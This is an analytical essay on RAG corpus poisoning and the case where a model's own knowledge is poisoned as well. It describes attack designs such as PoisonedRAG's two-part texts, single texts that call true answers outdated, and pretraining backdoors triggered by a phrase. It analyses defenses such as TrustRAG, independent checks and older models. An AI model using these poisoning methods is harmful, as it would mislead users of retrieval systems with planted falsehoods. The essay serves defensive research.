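# Independent checks on retrieved claims when a model's own knowledge may be poisoned

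## Why a model's own knowledge is used to check documents, and how that check fails

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches documents on the subject of a question, and a language model writes its answer from them. Without documents, the model can use only its parametric knowledge, which is what it can state from its weights, the numbers fixed by training. That knowledge includes nothing about events after the training data ended, and often little about narrow subjects such as one firm's internal rules. RAG supplements it with a collection of documents, and Bing, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews all use some form of RAG.

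A standard system works in two stages, which *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defenses, calls knowledge retrieval and answer generation. During retrieval, an encoder turns the question and every document in the collection into vectors, which are lists of numbers that lie close together when the texts are on similar subjects. The system picks the few documents, often five, whose vectors are nearest to the question's. During generation, the model receives the question, those documents and an instruction to answer from them. Neither stage tests whether a document is true, so anyone who can write a text whose vector is near enough to the question's can put it in front of the model.

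Corpus poisoning exploits this by placing false documents where the retrieval system will fetch them, such as on an editable wiki, on a fake news site or, if the attacker is an insider, among a company's own files. Tran and colleagues distinguish it from two related attacks that also plant documents. In a backdoor attack, the document takes effect only when the question contains a secret trigger, and in prompt injection, the document contains commands for the model. Corpus poisoning needs neither a trigger nor commands. The planted text is misleading evidence, which makes it hard to tell from an ordinary web page whose author made a mistake.

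*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) introduced the attack design that later work builds on. The attacker picks a target question and a false answer to it, for example "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" and "Tim Cook". The retriever must fetch each malicious text for that question, and the model must give the false answer after reading it. Because these two requirements can conflict, the attacker writes each text in two parts. One is a passage that leads a model to the false answer when it is the only context. The other goes before the passage and makes the whole text similar to the question. An attacker who knows nothing about the retriever can just use the question itself for this part. With five such texts per question in a database of 2,681,468 clean ones, the attack success rate (the share of targeted questions on which the system gives the attacker's answer) reached 97% on Natural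 Questions, a benchmark of real search queries.

A later attack plants only one text per question. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), it succeeded 85–97% of the time on the same benchmark across four GPT models, compared with 52–69% for a single text of the older design. The text calls the correct answer outdated and attributes the false one to the latest data.

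### Consulting the model's memory

One obvious defense is to compare the retrieved documents with each other and go with the majority. This fails when most of the retrieved documents are the attacker's, even if they are only a few among millions in the full collection. In the case that *Consistency Is the Attack Surface* (2026) examines, three coordinated documents fill most of the top five places, which gives the attacker the majority. Designers of defenses therefore wanted evidence from outside the retrieved set, and the most readily available source is the knowledge of the model that is already being used to answer the question.

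*TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a defense of this kind. Its first stage is a filter that doesn't use the model's knowledge. The filter sorts the retrieved documents into two clusters by their vectors and discards a cluster whose members are too similar, since texts that an attacker generates with one method for one question tend to have similar vectors. A single planted document doesn't form such a cluster. In that case the filter is designed to let nearly everything through, to avoid discarding good documents, and the second stage has to deal with the planted one.

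TrustRAG's second stage starts by giving the model the question with no documents. The model must write a helpful text of under 50 words, or "I don't know" if it is unsure. This text represents the model's parametric knowledge. TrustRAG adds it to the retrieved documents and prompts the model to consolidate them all, leaving out anything that is irrelevant, conflicts with other information or reads like an instruction, and giving priority to the most consistent information. In the last step, self-assessment, the model receives the question, the consolidated material and its own earlier text, with a warning that the external information may be untrustworthy, and gives the best answer it can. Suppose a planted document names Tim Cook as the head of OpenAI. A model trained on ordinary news names Sam Altman, as does a genuine article among the retrieved documents, so the planted document conflicts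 with both.

Zhou and colleagues removed one component at a time to measure what each contributes. The figures below show accuracy, then attack success, in percent, for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions.

| Configuration | One planted document | Five planted documents |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 26 / 73 | 2 / 98 |
| TrustRAG without the recalled text | 50 / 34 | 75 / 3 |
| TrustRAG without clustering | 69 / 18 | 55 / 39 |
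| Full TrustRAG | 82 / 9 | 83 / 2 |

Clustering provides nearly all the protection when the attack uses five documents. When it uses only one, the recalled text matters most, reducing attack success from 34% to 9% and raising accuracy from 50% to 82%. The defense requires three model calls instead of one and takes about twice as long to run.

These are large gains, but the benchmark overstates them. Llama-3.1-8B answers 70% of the Natural Questions items correctly from memory and 71% with clean documents and no defense, so its memory was about as good as the library. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, it answers only 38% correctly from memory, and a single planted document still succeeded 18% of the time against the full defense. The check can only be as good as what the model recalls. It is presumably also weak against a document that explains away the disagreement.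 *ToxicRAG* (2026) describes planted texts that admit the old answer, invent an event that changed it and credit the change to supposed authorities. The model cannot rule out a recent change, because its memory is always older than the library.

### The assumption about the attacker

TrustRAG's threat model lets the attacker inspect the database, the retriever and even the weights of an open model, and tailor documents to all three. However, the attacker can write only to the database. Under that assumption, it is reasonable for Zhou and colleagues to treat internal knowledge as something that "reflects the consensus from extensive pre-training", a body of text too large for one person to have distorted. Zou and colleagues, writing from the attacker's side, also left training data alone because compromising a model released by a company such as Meta or Google can be difficult.

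An attacker doesn't have to break into Meta or Google to poison a model's training data, because developers collect the text themselves, mostly from the public web. In pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, a model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of this text. Pretraining poisoning means placing false text where developers will collect it, often in the same places that feed a retrieval database. For example, one estimate is that malicious editors could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia. Zou and colleagues cite it to show that an attacker can reach a RAG system's library, and *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites it to show that an attacker can reach training data. Attackers can also post comments on web pages. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi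 and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an attempted comment on a crawled page has about a 0.13% chance of ending up in training text.

### How much false text it takes

Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make language models of every size they tested produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Until recently, people usually assumed that an attacker would need to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to attack. The study trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on 6 to 260 billion tokens (the word fragments in which developers count text), with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed in. Each poisoned document contained a stretch of ordinary text, the trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to write normally until it met the trigger. A hundred documents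 were too few, but 250 worked even on the largest model, where they made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens.

The experiment shows that the size of a training corpus does not by itself protect a model from poisoning, but it does not show that 250 web pages can plant a false belief in a model. A backdoor's trigger can be a string that almost never appears in ordinary text, so clean documents do nothing to counteract it, whereas a false statement about who runs OpenAI has to compete with every true statement on the subject. The backdoor also has to stay inactive on normal input, while a planted belief is useful to someone poisoning a RAG system only if it appears in answers to ordinary questions. Souly and colleagues say they explored a narrow subset of backdoors, and they leave open whether more complex behaviors need more data and whether the effect survives the later training that turns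 a raw model into an assistant.

For factual beliefs, the competition between true and false statements is the thing to measure, and Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, varied it directly. They took four models of the Qwen2.5 family, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and continued their pretraining on texts about 52 items of well-established knowledge, such as the fastest animal or the atomic number of gold. Each item had a true answer and a plausible false one (cheetah and tiger, 79 and 78), written up in the style of news reports, forum posts, encyclopedia entries and so on. The poison ratio was the share of these texts that contained the false answer. Besides reading the models' answers, the researchers tracked an internal preference,

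ΔLL = log p(true answer | question) − log p(false answer | question),

which falls below zero once the model assigns the false answer the higher probability.

At a poison ratio of 0.1, between 5% and 9% of answers gave the planted falsehood. This rose to 27–33% at 0.5 and exceeded 55% for every model at 0.9 and above, reaching about 64% in the largest. (The paper's abstract reports flips of more than 55% for ratios from 50% upward, which overstates the result at 0.5.) The share of unclear answers hardly changed. This weakens a defense that relies on the model to write "I don't know" when in doubt, because the models did not go through a stage of doubt. Preferences tended to stay stable for long stretches of training and then flip abruptly. When asked to justify a planted answer, models from early in the poisoned training produced fluent false explanations, which degenerated into repetition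 only with much more poison.

A ratio of 0.5 in this experiment means half of the statements about that item, in a training run that contained nothing else, so it can't be converted into a share of the internet or a number of web pages. An attacker would have to match a huge amount of true text about the capital of France, but a few dozen pages might be most of what exists on the safety record of a little-known product, and an invented event may have no competing text at all. This is an inference from the study's design, since every item was common knowledge and got comparable exposure. The exact percentages are not a reliable guide outside the study, which also tested no model larger than 7 billion parameters.

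*Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) comes closest to testing the kind of question that a defense like TrustRAG asks a model. Tian and Rizoiu continued training eight models, the largest with 48 billion parameters, on text that included 1,000 false statements per fact, of the form "The capital of France is Berlin". When asked directly and given the two candidate answers, the models favored the false one in 95.8–100% of cases. The false statements had much less effect when a decision depended on them indirectly. In a guessing game, a fixed rule picked a capital from eight cards based on the model's yes-or-no answers. False picks rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points over models trained on the true statements. The planted facts therefore had the most effect under direct questioning, which is how TrustRAG extracts a model's knowledge. Broad testing would probably not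 reveal the poisoning. On a general-knowledge benchmark, one poisoned model scored 0.31 points below the same model trained on the true statements, a difference within the noise.

The same paper also reports a test with real misinformation. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had actually taken legal action of some kind against 183 people and charged 24 over deliberately lit fires. Models were trained on 100 passages from such posts, which made up less than 2% of the text in that training run. Claims of arson arrests then appeared in 15 of their 36 answers about the fires, compared with 1 of 36 after neutral training. Most of the questions did not mention arson.

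However, Graf and colleagues found that instruction tuning weakened brand preferences they had planted in small models during pretraining, more so in the larger ones. About 40% of the effect remained at 65 million parameters and less than 15% at 709 million. Commercial models go through far more of this later training, so a planted claim may well reach the data and still have little effect on the finished model. This makes pretraining poisoning an unreliable way to attack any one model, but a defender can't easily tell which claims the model retained.

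### One claim in both channels

An attacker can combine the two attacks by publishing the same false claim where crawlers will collect it for training and where a retriever will find it, then waiting for a new model to be trained. This takes less coordination than it sounds, because one set of public web pages can serve both purposes. The people behind the bushfire posts presumably weren't trying to influence either training or retrieval.

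If the model has learned the same false claim that a planted document makes, TrustRAG's second stage reinforces that claim. The model first writes a short, confident text from memory, which contains the false claim. During consolidation, this text agrees with the planted document, while the genuine articles conflict with both. The prompt calls for removing conflicting material, so the model may discard the genuine articles. By the self-assessment step, the model's internal knowledge and the external information agree on the false claim.

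The clustering filter would still catch an attacker who plants five near-identical texts. A more careful attacker plants a single document, which the filter doesn't act on, so the defense relies on the text the model recalls from its own knowledge. With that text removed, attack success in this case was 34%. Poisoned recall should do worse than no recall because it supports the false answer, but TrustRAG's evaluation doesn't test this, so the size of the effect is unknown. How often the check and the documents are compromised together matters as much as the damage when they are. The probability that a check is compromised, given that the documents are, is called its overlap with the attack.

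The defender needs to replace the model's memory with an independent prior, a belief or record that whoever planted the claim is unlikely to have influenced. The system has four main ways to get one. It can ask an older model, whose training data ended before the claim appeared. It can ask a model from another developer, which may have learned from different text or from text filtered differently. It can look the claim up in a curated reference corpus, whose contents editors or officials choose. Or it can weight the retrieved sources by their provenance, the record of who produced each document, when, and from what earlier material.

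## What independence from an attacker means

A check can be independent of a retrieved document in one sense and still be useless against an attacker. Two sources can be independent in the errors they make, in where they got their information, or in who can tamper with them.

Statistical independence concerns errors. Two sources have it if, given the truth, knowing one source's answer doesn't help predict the other's. The truth has to be held constant because good sources often agree just by being right. *Belief Dependence* (Barnett, 2019), a philosophy paper on how to count agreeing opinions, gives the example of two people who each judge correctly five times out of six. On yes-or-no questions, they must agree at least two thirds of the time, even if they have never met.

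Causal independence concerns origins. Neither source took its answer from the other, and no common source further back supplied both.

A check is independent of the attacker if whoever corrupted the retrieved document probably did not corrupt the check as well. The overlap, b, measures how far a check falls short of this. It is 0 for a check the attacker can never corrupt and 1 for a check that is always corrupted when the documents are.

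Each kind of independence can hold without the other two, as the first three pairs in this table illustrate.

| Pair of sources | Statistical | Causal | From the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two newspapers that print one accurate news agency's reports | Yes | No | No |
| Two isolated people who judge chickens by the same method | No | Yes | No |
| An online encyclopedia and the old printed edition it grew out of | No | No | Yes |
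| Two unrelated wikis that anyone can edit | Yes | Yes | No |

As long as the news agency gets its facts right, the two newspapers' only errors are their own unrelated misprints. But someone who breaks into the agency's system can put the same false story in both papers. A study of the papers' past errors would not reveal this risk, because it would cover only the period before the break-in.

Barnett imagines millions of people who tell a chicken's sex from its strut, a method that is right 90% of the time, and one woman, Dawn, who uses its head movements and is also right 90% of the time. Even if the strut-watchers all discovered their method separately, they are wrong about the same birds, so their votes count as one. If Dawn disagrees with them, an onlooker should think either answer equally likely. An attacker who could change how a bird walks would fool all the strut-watchers at once.

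The online encyclopedia shares text and mistakes with its printed ancestor, but a person who edits the online article this week can't change a printed volume already on a shelf. The two wikis have different authors and unrelated mistakes, yet one person can post the same falsehood on both in an afternoon. An attacker can therefore become a common cause of error after the sources have been checked for common causes. For that reason, neither separate origins nor a record of uncorrelated errors, such as researchers measure between language models, is enough to establish that b is small.

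### What agreement is worth

Suppose that a check which the attacker has not touched agrees with a true claim with probability t and with a false one with probability e. Suppose also that a corrupted check always agrees with the planted claim. A planted claim can then win the check's agreement in two ways. With probability b the attacker corrupted the check too, and agreement is certain. With probability 1 − b the check is untouched, and it agrees by mistake with probability e. The likelihood ratio of agreement, which is how much more probable agreement is if the claim is true than if it is false, is therefore

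LR(agree) = t / (b + (1 − b)e).

The defender multiplies the prior odds that the claim is true by the ratio. The table below uses t = 0.8 and e = 0.05 for a claim that the defender initially thinks is as likely to be true as false. These values, and those in similar calculations, are illustrations, not measurements.

| Overlap (b) | Likelihood ratio of agreement | Probability of the claim after agreement |
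|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 94% |
| 0.2 | 3.3 | 77% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 0.9 | 0.88 | 47% |

An overlap of only 0.2 removes most of the value of agreement. A more accurate check can't restore it, because accuracy reduces the check's own mistakes but not how often the attacker reaches the check. Reducing e from 0.05 to 0.01 raises the ratio from 16 to 80 if there is no overlap, but only from 3.3 to 3.8 if the overlap is 0.2. Even a perfect check, with t = 1 and e = 0, has a ratio of 1/b, which is 5 at an overlap of 0.2 and 2 at an overlap of 0.5.

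At an overlap of 0.9, agreement counts slightly against the claim. A corrupted check always agrees, while an untouched one fails to agree with a fifth of true claims, so agreement is weak evidence of an attack. With these values of t and e, agreement counts against the claim once b exceeds about 0.79.

The formula assumes that attackers planted every false claim. Many false claims in a real library are honest mistakes, and the overlap is irrelevant to those. If attackers planted only a fraction a of the false claims, the denominator becomes e + ab(1 − e). When one false claim in ten is planted and the overlap is 0.5, the ratio is 8.2, more than five times its value when all false claims are planted. A defender who tests a check on ordinary errors will therefore overestimate how well it protects against attackers.

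### Contradiction and silence

A check can also contradict a claim, or return no result because it has no information on the subject. Suppose the untouched check contradicts 5% of true claims and 80% of false ones, and returns no result for 15% of each.

Overlap weakens the evidence from a contradiction much less than the evidence from agreement. A corrupted check never contradicts the planted claim, so a contradiction of that claim can only come from an uncorrupted check. The likelihood ratio for a contradiction is 0.05 / (0.8(1 − b)), which is 1/16 without overlap and 1/8 at an overlap of 0.5. At that level agreement is worth almost nothing (1.5), but a contradiction still divides the odds that the claim is true by eight. Overlap also causes more missed attacks, because the check now contradicts only 40% of planted claims instead of 80%. This analysis leaves out an attacker who corrupts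 only the check to make the system reject true documents.

If a source is equally likely to omit a claim whether it is true or false, the omission has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't change the odds. For example, a model whose training ended last year has no information about a resignation last week, whether or not it happened. But if a register of doctors omits 1% of licensed doctors and 95% of impostors, failing to find a name there divides the odds that the person is a licensed doctor by 95.

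Strictly, overlap makes a check's silence weak evidence for the claim, with a ratio of 1/(1 − b) in this example, because an attacker who had reached the check would have made it agree. This assumes that corrupted checks are never silent, so it is safer to treat silence as no evidence either way. Counting it as a pass would certainly be a mistake, because an attacker could then choose subjects that the check doesn't cover.

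### Do followers add anything?

Philosophers have studied the same problem in the case of a layperson deciding how much weight to give agreement among experts. Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, considers a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Their opinions always match his, so they are exactly as reliable as he is. Weighting each person by reliability would count every follower, but Goldman argues that none should count once the guru's opinion is known.

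His argument compares the likelihood ratio for one believer with the ratio for two. Let X be the first person's belief in a claim H, and Y the second person's. By the rules of probability,

P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)].

The first bracket is the value of X alone, so the second is what Y adds. For a blind follower, the second bracket is 1/1. It is also 1 if Y adopts X's belief only some of the time, as long as the rate is the same whether the belief is true or false, such as 80% in both cases or 40% in both. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. If X is a planted document and Y is the check, the second bracket is the overlap formula.

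Barnett describes a student, Chad, who copies his neighbor Beth's exam answer unless he rolls a six, in which case he writes the opposite. Chad is right more often than not, and nobody can predict his answer with certainty from hers. His answer still adds no evidence to hers, because anyone who already knows hers can learn from his only whether he rolled a six. Likewise, two language models that sometimes give different answers may be repeating the same source with some random variation.

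Y's agreement with X adds evidence only if Y is more likely to share X's belief when it is true than when it is false. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. Y may have reached the belief without relying on X, as a second eyewitness does. Or Y may have learned of it from X but examined X's reasons, and would have rejected them if they had been bad.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2007) rejects the general principle that dependent opinions add nothing, and gives a qualified defense of giving weight to how many experts hold a view. *Desacordo e Deferência a Especialistas*, Alves and Posselt's survey of the debate, retells one of his examples, in which several sensible people expect a cold day only because a weather forecaster predicted one. They may be bad at forecasting but good at judging forecasters, in which case their trust is evidence that she has a good record. The survey also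 includes Jennifer Lackey's example of two experts who separately read a new book in their field and accept its conclusion. The book is their only evidence for the conclusion, but each has used her own expertise to assess it, so a layperson who hears from both has more reason to believe the conclusion than one who hears from a single expert.

These cases threaten Goldman's view less than they seem to. On Barnett's account, an opinion is completely dependent on another if someone who knew the setup could have predicted it with certainty from the other. Suppose Chad checks the answer he copies and has a 50% chance of catching a mistake. He then agrees with all of Beth's correct answers and half of her wrong ones, which gives his agreement a ratio of 2. That is also the most that a perfect check can achieve at an overlap of 0.5. If Chad instead looks into how reliable Beth is in general and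 then copies her, his copying is informative only to someone who doesn't yet know what he found. Similarly, the agreement of the forecaster's followers is useful to a stranger but adds little for someone who has already seen her record.

Coady and Lackey are right that a shared source does not make a second opinion worthless. Against an attacker, though, filtering helps only if it stops false claims more often than true ones. Selecting training text for good writing does not make the claims in it more credible, because an attacker can write well. Coady also argues that people pass on a rumor only if they find it plausible, so wide circulation is evidence for it. In a review of Coady's book *What to Believe Now*, Alexandra (2014) finds his argument about experts persuasive but objects that a group with shared false beliefs will find false rumors plausible, as anti-Semitic communities in medieval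 Europe did with the blood libel. Alexandra cites research showing that workplace rumors tend to be accurate, but coworkers have a stake in the truth and often know which colleagues are reliable. Readers of an anonymous web page usually have neither advantage.

### Wheeler's second compiler

Computer security has faced a problem much like the poisoned model. A compiler translates source code, which people can read, into an executable, which a machine can run. Developers usually build a new version of a compiler with an existing one. Ken Thompson explained in a 1984 lecture, "Reflections on Trusting Trust", how an attacker could exploit this. The attacker alters a compiler's executable so that it adds a back door whenever it compiles the login program, and adds the same alteration whenever it compiles the compiler. The source code stays clean, so reading it doesn't reveal the attack, and recompiling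 it with the altered compiler reproduces the alteration.

Bruce Schneier recounts in *Countering "Trusting Trust"* that Thompson did this to an experimental victim and could then log in with full privileges and no password. The victim missed the attack even when examining the executables with a disassembler, a tool that turns them back into readable instructions, because the compiler had compromised the disassembler too.

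*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) develops a short 1998 posting by Henry Spencer into a remedy that uses a second compiler. The defender starts with the suspect executable, its source code, and the source code of its parent, the compiler that supposedly built it.

1. Compile the parent's source code with the second compiler.
2. Run the result to compile the suspect compiler's source code.
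3. Compare the output with the suspect executable, bit for bit.

Two different compilers will almost never translate the parent's source into the same machine code. But if both translations are correct and the parent compiler is deterministic (it always gives the same output for the same input), the two translations should produce identical output from the same input. If the suspect executable contains code that its source does not account for, the comparison in step 3 fails, unless the second compiler introduced exactly the same code.

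Wheeler calls the second compiler "trusted", meaning only that the defender has justified confidence that it contains nothing that would affect this test. It can be slow, or even malicious toward other programs. It must be free of the suspect compiler's compromise but doesn't have to be a better compiler, so the test requires very little beyond independence from the attacker.

One objection to the method came from an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, in which several people separately wrote programs to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Wheeler accepts the finding but denies that it matters much here. Programmers make the same mistakes because some parts of a specification are hard for everyone, but two compilers are very unlikely to acquire the same self-copying back door by accident.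 Correlated errors violate statistical independence, whereas the method needs independence from the attacker. A defender who checks one language model against another that makes similar mistakes can give the same reply.

Wheeler argues for comparing the two compilers even if the second is trustworthy enough to use as a check. A defender who used only the second compiler would have to protect it perfectly, while comparing the two forces the attacker to corrupt both. The defender can also choose the second compiler after the attack, or write one in secret. To be safe, an attacker would have to corrupt every compiler the defender might choose, with the same effect in each.

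Wheeler applied the method to four compilers. It detected a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler but also raised a false alarm on a small C compiler, whose first comparison failed because of uninitialized data and a bug in converting numbers. A mismatch shows that one of the method's assumptions is false, and the defender still has to find out which.

### Where the comparison with language models breaks down

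A bit-for-bit comparison makes accidental agreement practically impossible. In the overlap formula, e is then close to zero, so a match is worth nearly the maximum of 1/b. Factual answers can't be compared this way. One model might give a company's revenue for the calendar year and another for the financial year, and a single model may word its answer differently each time. A person or another model has to decide whether two answers agree, and will sometimes get it wrong. Short answers also match by chance or because of a common misconception, so e can be well above zero.

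When two models agree on a fact, there is also no equivalent of source code to settle whether the fact is right. Passing Wheeler's test shows only that anyone can find out what a compiler does by reading its source, not that the compiler is harmless. On his web page about the method, Wheeler mentions a 2016 discovery that Microsoft's Visual Studio was quietly adding data-reporting calls to the programs it compiled, which the test would not typically detect.

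The biggest difference is how much work it takes to reach the second system. An attacker who wants to corrupt another compiler has to write separate code for it, but a false claim on the public web can enter the training data of several developers with no extra work. Choosing the second model late therefore helps the defender much less, because the attacker doesn't need to know which model the defender will ask.

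### Hard cases

Suppose two witnesses say that a bridge has closed, and both read it in the same newspaper. If the second repeats whatever the paper prints, her agreement adds no evidence, and anyone who plants a story in the paper can get both witnesses to repeat it. If she is an engineer who would repeat 90% of true reports of this kind and 60% of false ones, her agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, meaning it is 1.5 times as likely if the report is true as if it is false. Now suppose the suspect evidence is a web page, and the attacker can publish web pages but can't get a story into the newspaper. Either witness is then a useful check on the page, although the two are still of little use as checks on each other. Independence therefore depends on both the check and the evidence being checked, so the same check can be independent of one document but not of another.

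A biased source that the attacker can't reach has an overlap of zero but may still be worth little. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, which found unfavorable conclusions in 38% of reports with nonprofit sponsors and 5% of those with drug company sponsors. A company archive that no outsider can alter might confirm 95% of true claims that flatter the company and 60% of false ones, a ratio of only 1.6. For damaging claims, it might confirm 30% of the true ones and 1% of the false ones, a ratio of 30. A defender who knows the direction of the bias can allow for it by using different values of t and e for different claims, but can't do the same for an attack nobody has noticed. If the company itself planted the claim, the archive's overlap is close to 1.

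If an older model's training data ended before the attacker published anything, the attacker can't have planted the claim in it, so b is zero for that claim. This is true even if the older model comes from the same developer. Such a model probably learned from much of the same text as the current model and makes many of the same mistakes, so it has neither statistical nor causal independence. The attacker could therefore pick a false claim that the older model already makes. If the attacker chooses questions that the developer's models tend to get wrong, and e rises to 0.5 as a result, agreement has a ratio of only 1.6 even with no overlap.

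Wheeler discusses the corresponding case for compilers. A compiler written long before the suspect one is unlikely to contain an attack on a program that didn't yet exist. An older version of the same compiler is a weaker test, because an attacker may have corrupted a common ancestor. In either case the defender needs proof of the old copy's age, such as original media or matching copies kept by separate parties. For a model, the defender needs to know when its training data ended and when the claim first appeared. If the campaign began before the older model's data ended, both models may have learned the claim, and their agreement could be no evidence that it is true.

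## Models trained before the claim appeared

A defender who checks a retrieved claim against an older model is relying on an argument about dates:

1. The claim first appeared on a particular date.
2. The model learned from no text written on or after that date.
3. A campaign that began on that date therefore can't have influenced the model.
4. If the model contradicts the claim, this is evidence that the claim is false.

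Both dates are harder to establish than they sound, and a contradiction can also mean that the world has changed since the model's training.

If the older model's answer matches the retrieved document, either the claim was circulating before the supposed campaign or the model happens to make the same mistake. For a long-established fact, such as the atomic number of gold, a match is good evidence that the claim did not start with the attacker.

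### When the claim first appeared

"Vegetative electron microscopy" sounds like a laboratory technique but means nothing. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr, 2025) traced the phrase to two unrelated accidents. First, a scanning error in two papers from the 1950s joined "vegetative" in one column of text to "electron" in the next. Then the phrase appeared in Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019, apparently because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers that contained it.

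Snoswell and colleagues tested which models had learned the phrase by giving them snippets of the original papers to continue. BERT (2018) and GPT-2 (2019) did not produce the phrase, but GPT-3 consistently did, and the error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5.

The difference between the clean older models and the contaminated newer ones probably comes from their training text rather than their age. The first Iranian paper came out before either BERT or GPT-2, and the faulty scans may have been online even longer. Snoswell and colleagues identify Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, as the most probable source of the phrase. Common Crawl supplied most of GPT-3's training text, whereas BERT was trained on Wikipedia and a collection of books, and GPT-2 on pages that Reddit users had linked to. A clean old model therefore doesn't prove that a claim is recent. A defender also can't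 count on the next release to be cleaner, because successive models from two companies reproduced the phrase once it had entered the data.

The origin of the invented disease bixonimania is much better documented. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team made up a condition that causes sore eyes and discolored eyelids, and blamed it on computer screens. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* recounts that they published two blog posts and two preprints about it in early 2024. The name of the preprints' lead author translates as "lying loser", and at least one preprint stated that it was made up. By April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini were describing the disease as real, and ChatGPT was telling users whether their symptoms matched it.

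Osmanovic Thunström wanted to show how training data reaches a chatbot's answers, but the speed with which chatbots picked up the claim suggests a different route. Training and releasing a model usually takes months, so text from early 2024 is unlikely to have been in the weights of chatbots that the public was using in April. They more probably found the posts by searching the web. If so, the episode is an example of corpus poisoning, and the same models without web access would have been unaffected. One could test this by switching off web search and asking models with training cutoffs before and after early 2024 about the claim, but the magazine reports no such test.

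Some scientists later cited the fake preprints. A retriever might fetch one of their papers, which has genuine authors and a later date than the hoax. The date of a retrieved document is only the latest date on which its claim could have started, so a defender who relies on it may choose a model trained after the claim appeared. It is safer to search for the earliest trace of the claim and choose a model trained well before that. An attacker would gain little by forging an early date, because an old model's failure to recognize a supposedly old fact is suspicious.

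### When the model's knowledge ends

A developer's announced cutoff is usually the date it stopped collecting training text. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) found that a model's knowledge often matches a much earlier date. The paper defines a model's effective cutoff for a resource, such as Wikipedia, as the date of the version that the model matches most closely. One model can have different effective cutoffs for Wikipedia, tax law and news.

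Their method uses perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to a model. For a text of N tokens it is

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(token i | the tokens before it)),

so a text that closely resembles the training data has low perplexity. Cheng and colleagues took 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles and collected a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. For each month they measured the perplexity of the articles' first 512 tokens, dropped the highest and lowest 2.5% of values and averaged the rest. The month with the lowest average is the effective cutoff. The results held up with as few as 100 articles, so a defender could apply the method to a specialist resource if old versions of it survive.

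RedPajama, an open imitation of Meta's first LLaMA model, was trained on data that included a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia, but the model best matched versions from mid-2019. More than 80% of the Wikipedia text in that data came from before 2023. Cheng and colleagues found two reasons. New Common Crawl collections contain many old copies of pages, and deduplication software misses copies with small differences, such as in spacing or citation numbers. The developers of another model, FalconRW, excluded Wikipedia's own site from its training data, but the model still matched Wikipedia as of about January 2020 because other sites copy the articles. Only models trained on the Pile, a dataset whose developers deliberately included its Wikipedia copy three times, had a sharp effective cutoff at the expected date, March 2020.

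These models are long out of date, but the distinction still matters because a defender needs both dates. Security depends on the date of the newest text in the training data. A defender who uses RedPajama is exposed to attacks up to 2023, so a single page from 2022 could have carried a planted claim into it, even though its knowledge of Wikipedia matches 2019. The effective cutoff matters for interpreting the model's output, which may contradict a true statement about something that changed in 2020.

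Newer text can also enter after pretraining, because people or other models may have written the example conversations used in instruction tuning long after the announced cutoff. A defender who knows only the pretraining cutoff doesn't know what instruction tuning added.

### ChronoGPT

Researchers in finance have tried to control both stages, because a model trained on later news can appear to predict share prices. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes ChronoGPT, a model trained only on text with a known publication date. The researchers first trained it on 7 billion tokens from before 2000, going through them about three times. They then continued one year at a time, with another 65 billion tokens in total, and saved a checkpoint (a fixed copy of the weights) for every year from 1999 to 2024.

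Later that year, He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, turned a larger version of the series into chat models. This required example conversations, but the public collections date from recent years, so the researchers used GPT-4.1 to check whether each conversation contained anything unknown or unimportant before 2000. They kept only the roughly 425,000 conversations that it passed with the highest confidence.

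The researchers acknowledge that GPT-4.1 may misjudge some conversations and that scanned documents sometimes carry the wrong date. The screening is also vulnerable to an attacker because it relies on GPT-4.1's own knowledge of when things became known. If GPT-4.1 had learned a planted claim as something long known, it would probably let the claim through.

To test whether later text had leaked into the training data, He and colleagues asked the models to complete sentences about US presidents and major events. No model correctly named a president or event from after its cutoff, while for earlier periods they got 67 of 83 presidents and 76 of 80 events right. This makes a large leak unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a stray page on an obscure subject, which is what an attacker would plant.

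A defender can also use the yearly checkpoints to date a claim. The SARS outbreak first appeared in the 2003 model's answers. The 2020 model completed a sentence about that year's global economy with "Spanish flu", and only the 2021 model named the coronavirus. If a supposedly long-established fact first appears in the 2021 model, it probably became common in the training text around that time.

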